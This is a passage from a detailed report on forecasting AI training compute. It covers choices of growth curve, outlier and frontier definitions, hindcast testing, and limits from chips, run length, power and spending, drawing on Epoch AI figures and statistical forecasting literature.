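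When Epoch AI looked at Google DeepMind's largest models separately, the curve with a jump had a BIC 34 points lower (better) than the simple exponential's and beat it in every bootstrap sample, but its cross-validated error was higher, at 1.50 against 1.37. Epoch kept the simple exponential.

For all notable models, no alternative curve was robustly better than the simple exponential, which gave growth of 4.1x a year. The three alternatives had BICs 3 to 9 points higher, and the cross-validated errors of all four curves were between 3.24 and 3.28. The curve with a jump had a lower BIC than the simple exponential in 46% of bootstrap samples, the curve with a change of slope in 42%, and the hyperbolic curve in 24%. The best-fitting change of slope was an acceleration to 5.6x a year after December 2018, whereas growth at the frontier slowed that year. Epoch could not rule out an acceleration.

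These choices affect a forecast much more than a description of the past. The next table starts from Gemini Ultra, a Google model from December 2023 that Epoch estimates took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and extrapolates each of Epoch's top-ten slopes for five years.

| Curve | Growth a year | Five-year growth | Compute in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential, with AlphaGo | 5.26x | 4,000-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
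| Jump, without AlphaGo | 4.82x | 2,600-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Jump, with AlphaGo | 4.35x | 1,560-fold | 7.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Change of slope, without AlphaGo | 4.17x | 1,260-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Change of slope, with AlphaGo | 3.33x | 410-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The highest forecast in the table is about ten times the lowest. By comparison, varying the straight line's slope within Epoch's interval changes the forecast by a factor of at most 1.5 either way over five years. The table probably understates the gap between forecasts, because it starts them all from the same model. When growth has slowed, a straight line fitted to the whole history tends to end above the latest data, so a forecaster who extended that line would also start too high.

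### Two outliers from 2017

The slope of the straight line is 5.3x a year with or without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both systems date from 2017, near the middle of the period, where a high point raises the whole line without tilting it much. In a line with a kink around 2018, they are next to the kink and pull it up, which makes the line steeper before it and flatter after it. Removing the two systems raises the slope after the kink from 3.3x to 4.2x a year, which makes a five-year forecast three times as high.

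Much of the AlphaGo systems' apparent influence on estimates of recent growth comes from fitting a continuous line through them. Epoch AI's main text says a change of slope, with growth of 3.3x afterwards, fits best when the data include these systems. But the appendix gives a lower BIC for a jump on the same data, and the jump implies growth of 4.4x. If a forecaster uses the curve with the lowest BIC both with and without the AlphaGo systems, removing them changes estimated recent growth only from 4.4x to 4.2x.

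Sevilla and colleagues had found a similar effect in record-setting models from 2016 to 2022. Compute doubled every 7.5 months when they excluded the two systems and more slowly when they included them, though the paper gives the slower doubling time as about a year in the text and 8.5 months in a table. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who pointed out that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

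Epoch excluded both systems because of their simulated games and their intensive reinforcement learning. The second reason made sense in a study mainly about models that learn from existing data, but it is less convincing now that language model developers also use reinforcement learning heavily. A forecaster who counts reinforcement learning compute for a 2026 model should at least show the result with AlphaGo's compute included.

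### Language models that were catching up

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from the Transformer's release in June 2017 to May 2024, much faster than in the field as a whole. A simple exponential fitted to the ten largest language models gave 10x a year. But a line with a change of slope in June 2020 fit better, with a BIC 15 points lower, and gave growth of only 5.0x a year after that date. It also reduced the cross-validated error from 0.51 to 0.42, a larger improvement than the 2018 break gave for the frontier without AlphaGo.

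Epoch's explanation is that language models started far behind the largest AI systems in training compute and grew quickly until they caught up, around the time of GPT-3. If language models start 1.5 orders of magnitude below the frontier and grow 12x a year while the frontier grows 4x, the gap shrinks by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and closes in just over three years. After that, the largest language models are the frontier, so the two trends have to merge.

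Training compute for language models might have kept growing at its earlier pace and raised the growth rate of the whole frontier to match. Epoch's data suggest that language models slowed to the frontier's rate instead, though Epoch says the evidence also allows growth of up to 7x a year. A forecaster in 2020 could have fitted the earlier years well and still not known which would happen. Over five years, assuming growth of 10x a year when the actual rate is 5x makes a forecast 32 times too high, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

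More flexible curves can produce even worse forecasts. For all notable language models, the best-fitting curve with a jump placed it in November 2022, followed by growth of 71x a year, or about 5,000-fold over two years. In this case both scores correctly favored the simple exponential, which had a BIC 12 points lower and a smaller cross-validated error.

### What counts as the frontier

The definition of "frontier" determines which models a curve has to fit. Among definitions based on rank, the choice hardly changes the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI's simple exponential gives growth of between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for definitions from the running top five to the running top twenty.

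Other definitions of a frontier model give different growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues classed a model from 2016 or later as "large-scale" if the log of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. They picked out the large models by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced the selection. On data to May 2024, Epoch found that this older definition gave growth of 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the top ten. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of six. The older definition probably gives a lower rate because its threshold moves with the average of all notable models, so the models above it tend to grow at about the same rate as that average, which grew 4.1x a year.

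Sevilla and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations increased the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and lengthened the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They called these differences small, and they are small compared with the effect of switching to a definition based on rank.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a Georgetown University analysis, used a third definition, which included only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. A kinked line with a slowdown had a BIC 32 points better than a straight line. This agrees with Epoch's later result, but Lohn's definition is more sensitive to outliers. A single run that raises the record tenfold also raises Lohn's entry threshold tenfold, whereas it displaces only one model from a top-ten list.

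Lohn took the slowdown as an early sign that diminishing returns were discouraging investment, but the statistical test could not establish that. A kinked line slows once and then grows steadily, so its good fit doesn't show whether growth will slow again. Epoch found much the same kink five months later and still recommended its baseline of 4–5x a year.

A narrower selection can instead raise the estimate. Counting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models would give 10.9x growth a year, about twice the 5.3x Epoch AI found for all of OpenAI's largest models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5x a year since 2020 for the five largest language models. That is close to the 5.3x from 2010 to 2024, but the two figures cover different models and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that the 2018 slowdown has reversed.

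Some analysts doubt that the largest models belong on the same curve as the rest. In 2018, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated from 15 systems that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months for the same years. To explain the slower growth that followed, they suggested either that a single trend had slowed after 2017, or that very large company-funded models had begun a separate trend in late 2015 and the earlier fit had mixed the two groups. They favoured the second explanation, partly because it seemed to match the years after 2017 better, but said they were not confident in the distinction. Epoch has since returned to a single trend for frontier models, with one change in growth rate.

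### Why a good fit can forecast badly

In Sevilla and colleagues' paper, a straight line explained 95% of the variation in log compute among seven large-scale models from September 2015 to December 2017, with growth of 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Among the next fifteen large-scale models, up to February 2022, growth was 0.4 OOM a year. Extending the first line for four years would have given a forecast 3.2 OOM too high from the slope alone, a factor of about 1,600. The line fit so closely because there were few models and they came from a short, unusual period.

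Cross-validation gives only limited protection against choosing the wrong growth curve. If a random fold contains a model from 2019, the analyst predicts it with a curve fitted to models from both before and after 2019. The later models show where the trend went, which a forecaster in 2019 could not have known, and help to locate the 2018 kink. So the score mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps in past data, not how well it predicts the future. Splitting the data into consecutive blocks doesn't solve the problem, because every block except the last is still predicted with later data.

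Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, used 62 real time series to test eleven methods of estimating a model's future error. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then compared its estimate with the model's actual error on the remaining 30%. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error. Randomised cross-validation still gave the best estimates for the 31 series whose average and variability stayed stable over time, but it was among the worst methods for the 31 unstable series, where tests that kept the data in time order did better.

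Training compute clearly belongs with the unstable series, but Cerqueira and colleagues predicted one step ahead from half-hourly, hourly and daily data, while compute forecasters want to predict years ahead from a few dozen irregularly spaced models. The result therefore supports distrust of random folds for compute, but we can't use it to estimate how far Epoch's errors are understated.

No score based on past data can reveal a break that hasn't happened yet. If growth slows from 7x to 4x a year just after the last observation, a five-year forecast at the old rate will be 16 times too high, however well the curve fitted the past data. Recent breaks are also hard to find. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a break. This stops a few recent releases from producing an absurd growth rate, but it also prevents the test from placing a break among the latest nine models. Epoch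 AI has also described a possible future break, which could come soon if leading labs use so much of the world's AI computing capacity that their growth depends more directly on total chip production.

### Breaks and the case for simple trends

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that structural breaks, especially sudden shifts in the level of a series, cause forecast failure, and that a misspecified model rarely does so by itself. Economists use "forecast failure" in a narrow sense, which Hendry and Clements define as a significant deterioration from the accuracy that forecasters expected, usually on the basis of past performance. A model with the wrong growth curve can therefore be very inaccurate without failing in this sense, for example if it has always missed by a factor of three and still does.

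The wrong growth curve can affect a compute forecast the way a structural break does. If the true trend bends and the forecaster keeps the old slope, the errors grow every year, all in the same direction. Hendry and Clements conclude that when shifts occur, the curve that best fits the past need not give the best forecasts. In one comparison they cite, crude extrapolations that fitted poorly were more accurate than the Norwegian central bank's economic model up to four quarters ahead, but less accurate at twelve.

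In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) are more hopeful about simple trends. They predicted the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at each past date. Some of the cost histories included clear breaks, but they found that these were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) likewise calls simple extrapolation well tested in many fields, though he objects to using it for tasks that AI can't yet do. His objection applies less to compute, which has a long measured history.

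These positions are closer than they first appear. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest value, as Epoch did with GPT-3, and added the average yearly change for each year ahead. On average, this was more accurate than extending a fixed line through the whole history, especially at short horizons. Hendry and Clements similarly say that simple methods win forecasting competitions because they adapt quickly after a shift, not because they are simple; a fixed straight line is also simple, but it forecasts badly.

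Starting from the latest value helps less when the growth rate changes, because the average yearly change still includes the old rate until enough new data arrive. The latest year's growth reflects the new rate at once, but it is too noisy to use when measured from single models. If each model typically misses the trend by 0.7 OOM, growth measured from two models a year apart has a typical error of 1 OOM, which becomes 5 OOM over five years. Averaging ten models at each end would reduce the five-year error to about 1.6 OOM if their misses were independent. A fit to several recent years is therefore a reasonable compromise for compute, but the forecaster has to test how many years to include.

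### Testing the curve alone

To isolate this source of error, a forecaster should change only the curve and keep the same compute figures, definition of the frontier and rule for outliers. Switching from the top-ten definition to Lohn's while also adding a kink to the curve would mix two effects.

The forecaster then makes hindcasts from successive start dates, a method called rolling-origin evaluation. Starting from the end of 2016, the forecaster fits each curve only to models released by then and predicts the training compute of those released one, three and five years later. The forecaster then repeats this with data to the end of 2017, 2018 and so on. According to a guide from the R Project, which develops statistical software, an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor forecasting model look better than a more appropriate one if the test uses a single start date. For example, a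 test that started only from late 2017 would depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero. The outlier rule must also be one that a forecaster could have applied at the time.

Rival growth curves should be tested on the same outcomes. If one curve predicts 10²⁷ FLOP and another predicts 10²⁸, the forecasts differ by one order of magnitude however much compute the eventual model uses. But a single model's scatter around the trend can affect which forecast is closer, so the comparison needs many models. It should also check whether the curves miss in the same direction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that assumed costs fall steadily over time with forecasts that tied costs to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two sets of errors had the same sign and a similar size. If rival compute curves also miss together, switching between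 them won't fix the problem, which may be caused by a break in the trend that none of them included.

A curve with a break can also forecast worse than a straight line because its extra constants are hard to estimate, even if its shape is right. To distinguish this problem from a wrong shape, the forecaster can simulate histories from a straight line and from a kinked one, with realistic scatter, and fit both curves to each history. If the straight line often forecasts better even when the true trend has a kink, its success in real hindcasts is weak evidence that growth was constant.

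The main limitation is the short record. Five-year forecasts that start a year apart are fitted to mostly the same data and cover many of the same outcomes. The data run from 2010 to 2026, and the first fit uses at least five years of them, which leaves room for only two five-year forecast periods that don't overlap.

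## Leaving out limits on chips, time and money

The record is too short for many hindcasts, so forecasters also need to check whether the growth a curve predicts is physically possible. A curve may fit every model since 2010 and still be misspecified because it ignores why training compute grew. Companies bought more chips, waited for faster ones and ran them for longer, and each of these has a limit that a curve fitted to past data doesn't show.

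### Four factors

The hardware method of estimating one model's compute also works as a growth model:

C = N × s × u × T

Training compute is N × s × u × T, where N is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip, u the utilisation and T the length of the run. The annual growth factors of these terms also multiply, so their logs add. If each year the number of chips doubles and runs become 1.5x longer, with s and u fixed, compute triples each year, a growth rate of about 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.

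Epoch AI used this equation to break down growth in frontier models since 2018. It fitted a straight line to the log of each factor over time and repeated the fit on 500 bootstrap samples. Each factor's share of growth is its log growth divided by the total log growth of all the factors. The shares below use the median growth rates.

| Factor | Growth a year | 80% interval | OOM a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
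| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.23 | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.18 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.15 | 27% |

The three medians multiply to 3.6x a year, while a direct fit to training compute gave 4.2x, with an 80% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, since many models have a known chip count but no known run length, or the reverse. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year, which was not statistically different from the direct fit. A forecaster who multiplied the three medians would still underestimate compute by a factor of two after five years.

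Epoch left out utilisation because it had figures for only 22 models. Those figures suggested that utilisation grew 1.1x a year, about 7% of the total growth. The other shares depend somewhat on the sample. Chips accounted for 48% of the growth when the sample was the five largest models instead of the ten largest.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides data on hardware that can be used to check the trend in training compute. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year. Training runs also became 1.4x to 1.5x longer each year. Multiplying the growth in performance and run length implies that training compute grew 3.5x to 3.8x a year, a little below the trend.

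### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but it then commits to older chips and older methods. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that chips deliver 1.35x more performance per dollar. Together, these make a dollar of training 4.05x more productive each year. In a simple version of the trade-off, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date achieves:

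useful training ∝ T × 4.05⁻ᵀ

This is highest when T = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch's median, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

By the same formula, a six-month run and a twelve-month run each achieve about 94% of the maximum, so a developer would lose little by training for a full year, or by stopping at six months to get its model sooner. Faster progress would shorten the best run length, to under six months if algorithms improved 6x a year.

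Epoch found that the length of training runs for the five largest language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. At that rate, they would reach the limit in May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached the limit already.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the growth from longer training runs leaves 3.6x a year, or 2.9x to 4.3x across that interval. A forecast that kept the 5x rate for five years after runs stopped lengthening would be 5.4 times too high, or 0.73 orders of magnitude. If longer runs contributed 1.53x a year, as in the decomposition, the forecast would be 8.4 times too high.

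Developers could make up the difference with more chips. To hold the trend at 5x a year, the number of chips per run would have to grow about 2.4x a year instead of 1.7x. Epoch AI suggests that companies could build clusters faster, spread a run over several clusters, or add new chips to a run already under way. There is some sign of faster building, as Epoch reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. If each record run used the same fraction of the largest site, compute could grow 3.3x a year with no change in run length.

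### The largest run's share of the world's chips

A single run can't use more chips than exist. If σ is the run's share of the world's AI computing capacity K, then C = σ × K × u × T, and σ must grow by:

growth in σ = growth in C / (growth in K × growth in u × growth in T)

Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. If training compute grows 5x a year, utilisation stays constant and runs lengthen 1.4x a year, a frontier run's share of that capacity needs to rise only 1.08x a year. Once runs stop lengthening, the share must rise 1.5x a year, so training reaches the limit on chips sooner.

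Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same total peak speed. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that the conversion uses 8-bit speeds where a chip supports them. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs used to train GPT-6 Astra equal about 250,000 H100s. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. With 3.3x annual growth, the total would have been 27 million by the end of March 2026. If Astra was trained around then, its training used about 1% of the world's capacity.

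The 3.3x rate is probably too high for the years ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, growth in total capacity gradually approaches that rate. Epoch estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025, which means companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If purchases then grow 2.5x a year, the total reaches 53 million at the end of 2026, 137 million at the end of 2027 and 345 million at the end of 2028. Its annual growth falls from 3x in 2025 to 2.7x in 2026, 2.6x in 2027 and 2.5x in 2028.

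Epoch AI saw hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips. Quarterly figures are also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one fiscal quarter of 2026 to the next.

How long the share can rise depends on how many chips one company could use for one run. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* assumed that a single run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. This assumed that the largest company would have a third of all chips and could use 80% of them for training. The one-third figure was based on Google, which owns the most AI chips but rents many of them out. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch's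 later estimates put Google DeepMind slightly below OpenAI.

The 80% also looks high, because a later study by Epoch AI found that AI companies split their power use about equally among training, experiments and serving users. The next table starts from a 1% share in spring 2026 and assumes that compute grows 5x a year with no further increase in run length.

| Largest share one run could take | Capacity grows 3.3x a year | Capacity grows 2.5x a year |
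|---|---|---|
| 4% (a developer with 12.5% of chips, a third of them training) | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 10% (the same developer, 80% of them training) | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 26% (Epoch's 2024 assumption) | 7.8 years | 4.7 years |

A developer can also raise its share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch, Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20%, and their holdings grow a third faster than the total. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. So the world's chip supply probably won't stop 5x growth in 2027, but it could around 2030, or sooner if developers keep most of their chips for other work.

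### What else companies do with their chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Astra's 250,000 would have been about 14% of that. If OpenAI raised the fraction to 80%, it could train a model with 5.6 times as much compute without adding chips. This one-time gain would equal only about thirteen months of growth at 5x a year.

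It would also have to give up other uses. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development (R&D) and serving users. Even within R&D, the final runs that produce released models take a small part. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts these runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

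If the 2024 percentage still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of OpenAI's compute for the year. That is compatible with one run using 14% of the chips, because using that share for four months takes just under 5% of a year's capacity. A forecaster who confuses a share of the chips with a share of the year's compute can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Demand from users, however, discourages longer or larger training runs, because a company that can sell all its spare GPU time loses revenue when it uses that time for training. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year.

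### What the growth costs

Training compute equals spending multiplied by operations per dollar. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x. Multiplied together, these give compute growth of 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x. Most of the growth therefore comes from companies spending more, with cheaper computing contributing only about a quarter on a log scale.

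OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024. If that spending grew 3.5x a year, it would reach about $900 billion in 2030. Epoch expected all capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. With chips improving 1.49x a year, that pays for 2.5x annual growth in capacity, the same as Epoch's figure for new chips.

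AI developers have grown faster than this by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. According to Epoch's *The finances of AI*, compute cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows the strain of compute spending on its finances. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17 billion but the company returned to an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) ties the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice. The filing also lists $895.4 billion in compute commitments, which would last about 22 years at the third quarter's rate of spending, but only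 about three if spending kept quadrupling.

Epoch argued in August 2026, using Anthropic as its example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also summarises a June analysis in which the combined capital spending of five large technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations. Companies can cover that gap for a while by borrowing. Financing gets harder once the leading developers already use most of the world's chips, because keeping their compute growing 4x a year would then require total AI spending to grow about 2.7x a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of world output. Epoch considers growth like this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate the whole economy.

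### The 2024 limits and what has changed

Epoch's 2024 study estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030. It used simulation to combine ranges for dozens of inputs.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
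| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Nine months or less of sequential steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which is enough for training compute to keep growing 4x a year. It also concluded that power would be the first constraint to limit that growth.

Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to be 4x more efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3x longer. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). If developers stay with 16-bit arithmetic, it would need closer to 12 GW.

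For data, Epoch assumed the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 0.3 × tokens², so doubling the supply of data allows four times the compute. Latency limits training speed because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch must pass through every layer in order. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so eventually the run can't finish in time however many chips it uses.

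Since then, the supply of power and chips has grown quickly. The largest data centres now approach 1 GW, and the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a site will reach 5 GW in late 2028, earlier than the date given in the study. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The study had projected about 30 GW for all AI data centres in the United States by 2030.

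Chips also look less restrictive for a run of this size. The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, according to the study. If capacity follows the 2.5x path above, that would be 15% of the world total at the end of 2027 and 6% a year later. High-bandwidth memory, one of two bottlenecks in AI chip production identified in the study, may still be a constraint. Its share of AI chips' component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

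The data limit has become harder to interpret. The study left out synthetic data, and its formula describes pretraining, so it sets no limit on compute for reinforcement learning. The latency limit is still far off, with the low end of its range at about 3,000 times Epoch's estimate of Astra's training compute.

Construction plans can also reveal a coming slowdown, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running for nine months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 30 times the Astra estimate. Existing chips could therefore support about two more years of growth at 5x a year. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, single-site capacity will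 have grown only about 2.2x a year from November 2026, well below the recent 3.3x.

2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 213 times Epoch's estimate for Astra. Record training compute would reach that level around the start of 2030 if it grew 5x a year. It would get there at the end of 2030 if it grew 3.6x a year, the rate if training runs stop getting longer. If it grew only as fast as new chip capacity, at 2.5x a year, it would get there in mid-2032.

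### How component models go wrong

Splitting growth into its causes doesn't guarantee a better forecast. A model that does this has more inputs that can be wrong, and the connections between them are often harder to estimate than the inputs themselves.

A common mistake is to treat the drivers as independent. Suppose a forecaster's estimates of the number of chips and of run length each have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. The uncertainty about their product depends on how the two are correlated.

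| Correlation | Standard deviation of the product | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 OOM | 3.1x either way |
| 0 | 0.42 OOM | 5.0x either way |
| +0.5 | 0.52 OOM | 7.2x either way |

Epoch's 2024 study included correlations chosen by judgement. It set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, since a company that invests in one will probably invest in the other. It also set a correlation of +0.5 between run length and growth in chip production because developers would train for longer if chips were scarce, but that reasoning implies a negative correlation. If the simulation used the sign printed in the study's table, it tended to pair scarce chips with short runs, which made the range of outcomes too wide.

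A forecaster can test whether the factors are independent by taking models with known chip counts and run lengths, subtracting each factor's trend and checking whether the remainders are correlated. Epoch's decomposition allows a cruder check. If the errors in its three growth rates were independent, the 80% interval for their product would be about ±0.074 OOM a year. The interval for models with all three figures is ±0.069, so there is little sign that one factor offsets another. A test on the individual models would be much stronger, because this check only compares uncertainty in trends.

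When an input runs short, developers can often substitute another, so a forecast that ignores substitution is usually too low. A model that holds run length constant from 2027 and keeps every other factor on its previous trend gives 3.6x growth instead of 5x. If developers use additional chips to make up half of the lost growth, measured on a log scale, growth is 4.2x. If they make up all of it, growth stays at 5x and the trend doesn't reveal the limit on run length. Developers can also replace one large site with several smaller ones, or 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit.

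Forecasters can measure how far developers make up for a shortage of one input with more of another by finding times when one input stalled and checking whether the others rose above their trends. Chinese developers offer a comparison because US export controls restrict the chips they can buy. If they train for longer than American companies on models of similar compute, forecasters can estimate how much of a chip shortage longer runs make up for. The comparison should use models from the same year, since run lengths have risen everywhere.

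Leaving out a constraint makes the forecast too high. Epoch's 2024 study calculated how much training compute would be feasible and deliberately left open whether anyone would pay for it. A developer may use far less compute for a model than its chips allow. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which could perform roughly 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under 3% of that amount. For those models, a forecast based on Anthropic's chips and the length of a run would have been too high by more than 1.4 orders of magnitude, even with perfect data on the hardware.

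Forecasters can look for missing constraints by calculating the share of the world's chips that a forecast implies, the share of the developer's own compute, the power demand, and the cost relative to revenue. A share above 100% rules the forecast out, and any value far above past levels needs an explanation. Forecasters can then repeat the calculation for past years and record what fraction of the feasible compute the largest training run used. If that fraction has been steady, they can multiply it by the compute that will be feasible in a future year to get a forecast. If it has varied, the model still omits something that determines how much compute developers choose to use for training.

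## Uncertainty in growth rates and break dates

Even if a forecaster uses the right curve and accounts for every important limit on chips, time and money, the curve's growth rate is still an estimate from past models. A slightly different set of releases would have given a different rate. This error depends more on how many years the data cover than on how many models they contain.

### The forecast variance of a straight line

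Take the simplest trend, log C = a + bt + ε, and fit it by least squares to n models. Assume that the models' ε values are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. If yᵢ is the log of model i's compute, the estimated slope is:

b̂ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Sₜₜ, where Sₜₜ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Substituting the true line plus scatter εᵢ for yᵢ gives b̂ − b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)εᵢ / Sₜₜ, so scatter tilts the fitted line just as errors in recorded compute do. Because the εᵢ are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/Sₜₜ.

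A least-squares line always passes through the average date t̄ and the average log compute ȳ. The forecast for a later date t* is therefore ȳ + b̂(t* − t̄), and it can miss for three reasons. The new model has its own scatter, with variance σ². The average ȳ comes from only n models, which adds σ²/n. The distance t* − t̄ multiplies any error in the slope, which adds σ²(t* − t̄)²/Sₜₜ. Errors in ȳ and b̂ are uncorrelated because the deviations tᵢ − t̄ sum to zero, so:

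variance of the forecast error = σ²[1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Sₜₜ]

The next table applies the formula to 60 models spread evenly over six years, with σ = 0.7 OOM. This gives an Sₜₜ of 180 and a standard error for the slope (the standard deviation of its estimate) of 0.052 OOM a year. The columns are standard deviations in OOM, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Years after the last model | Scatter | Level | Slope | Total |
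|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Slope error grows in proportion to the forecast's distance from the middle of the data, not the end. With data centered three years before the last model, a forecast one year past that model already includes four years of slope error.

The starting point of a forecast matters when the trend covers a long history. For the frontier trend from 2010 to May 2024, slope error over five years is ±0.17 orders of magnitude if the forecast starts from the latest model. If the forecast is read off the fitted line instead, the error is ±0.41, because the error in the annual growth rate is multiplied by about twelve years rather than five, assuming the models are evenly spread over the period.

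The formula also treats σ as known. When the forecaster estimates σ from the same data, a 90% interval needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.64 standard errors. The multiplier is 1.70 for 30 models and 2.35 for five.

### Projecting published intervals

Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, and 4.4x a year for models since February 2022. The table compounds these and two other rates over three years. The annual rates and their 90% intervals are Epoch's, and the three-year figures are calculated from them.

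| Data | Growth a year | 90% interval | Growth over three years | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 51x to 97x | 1.9 |
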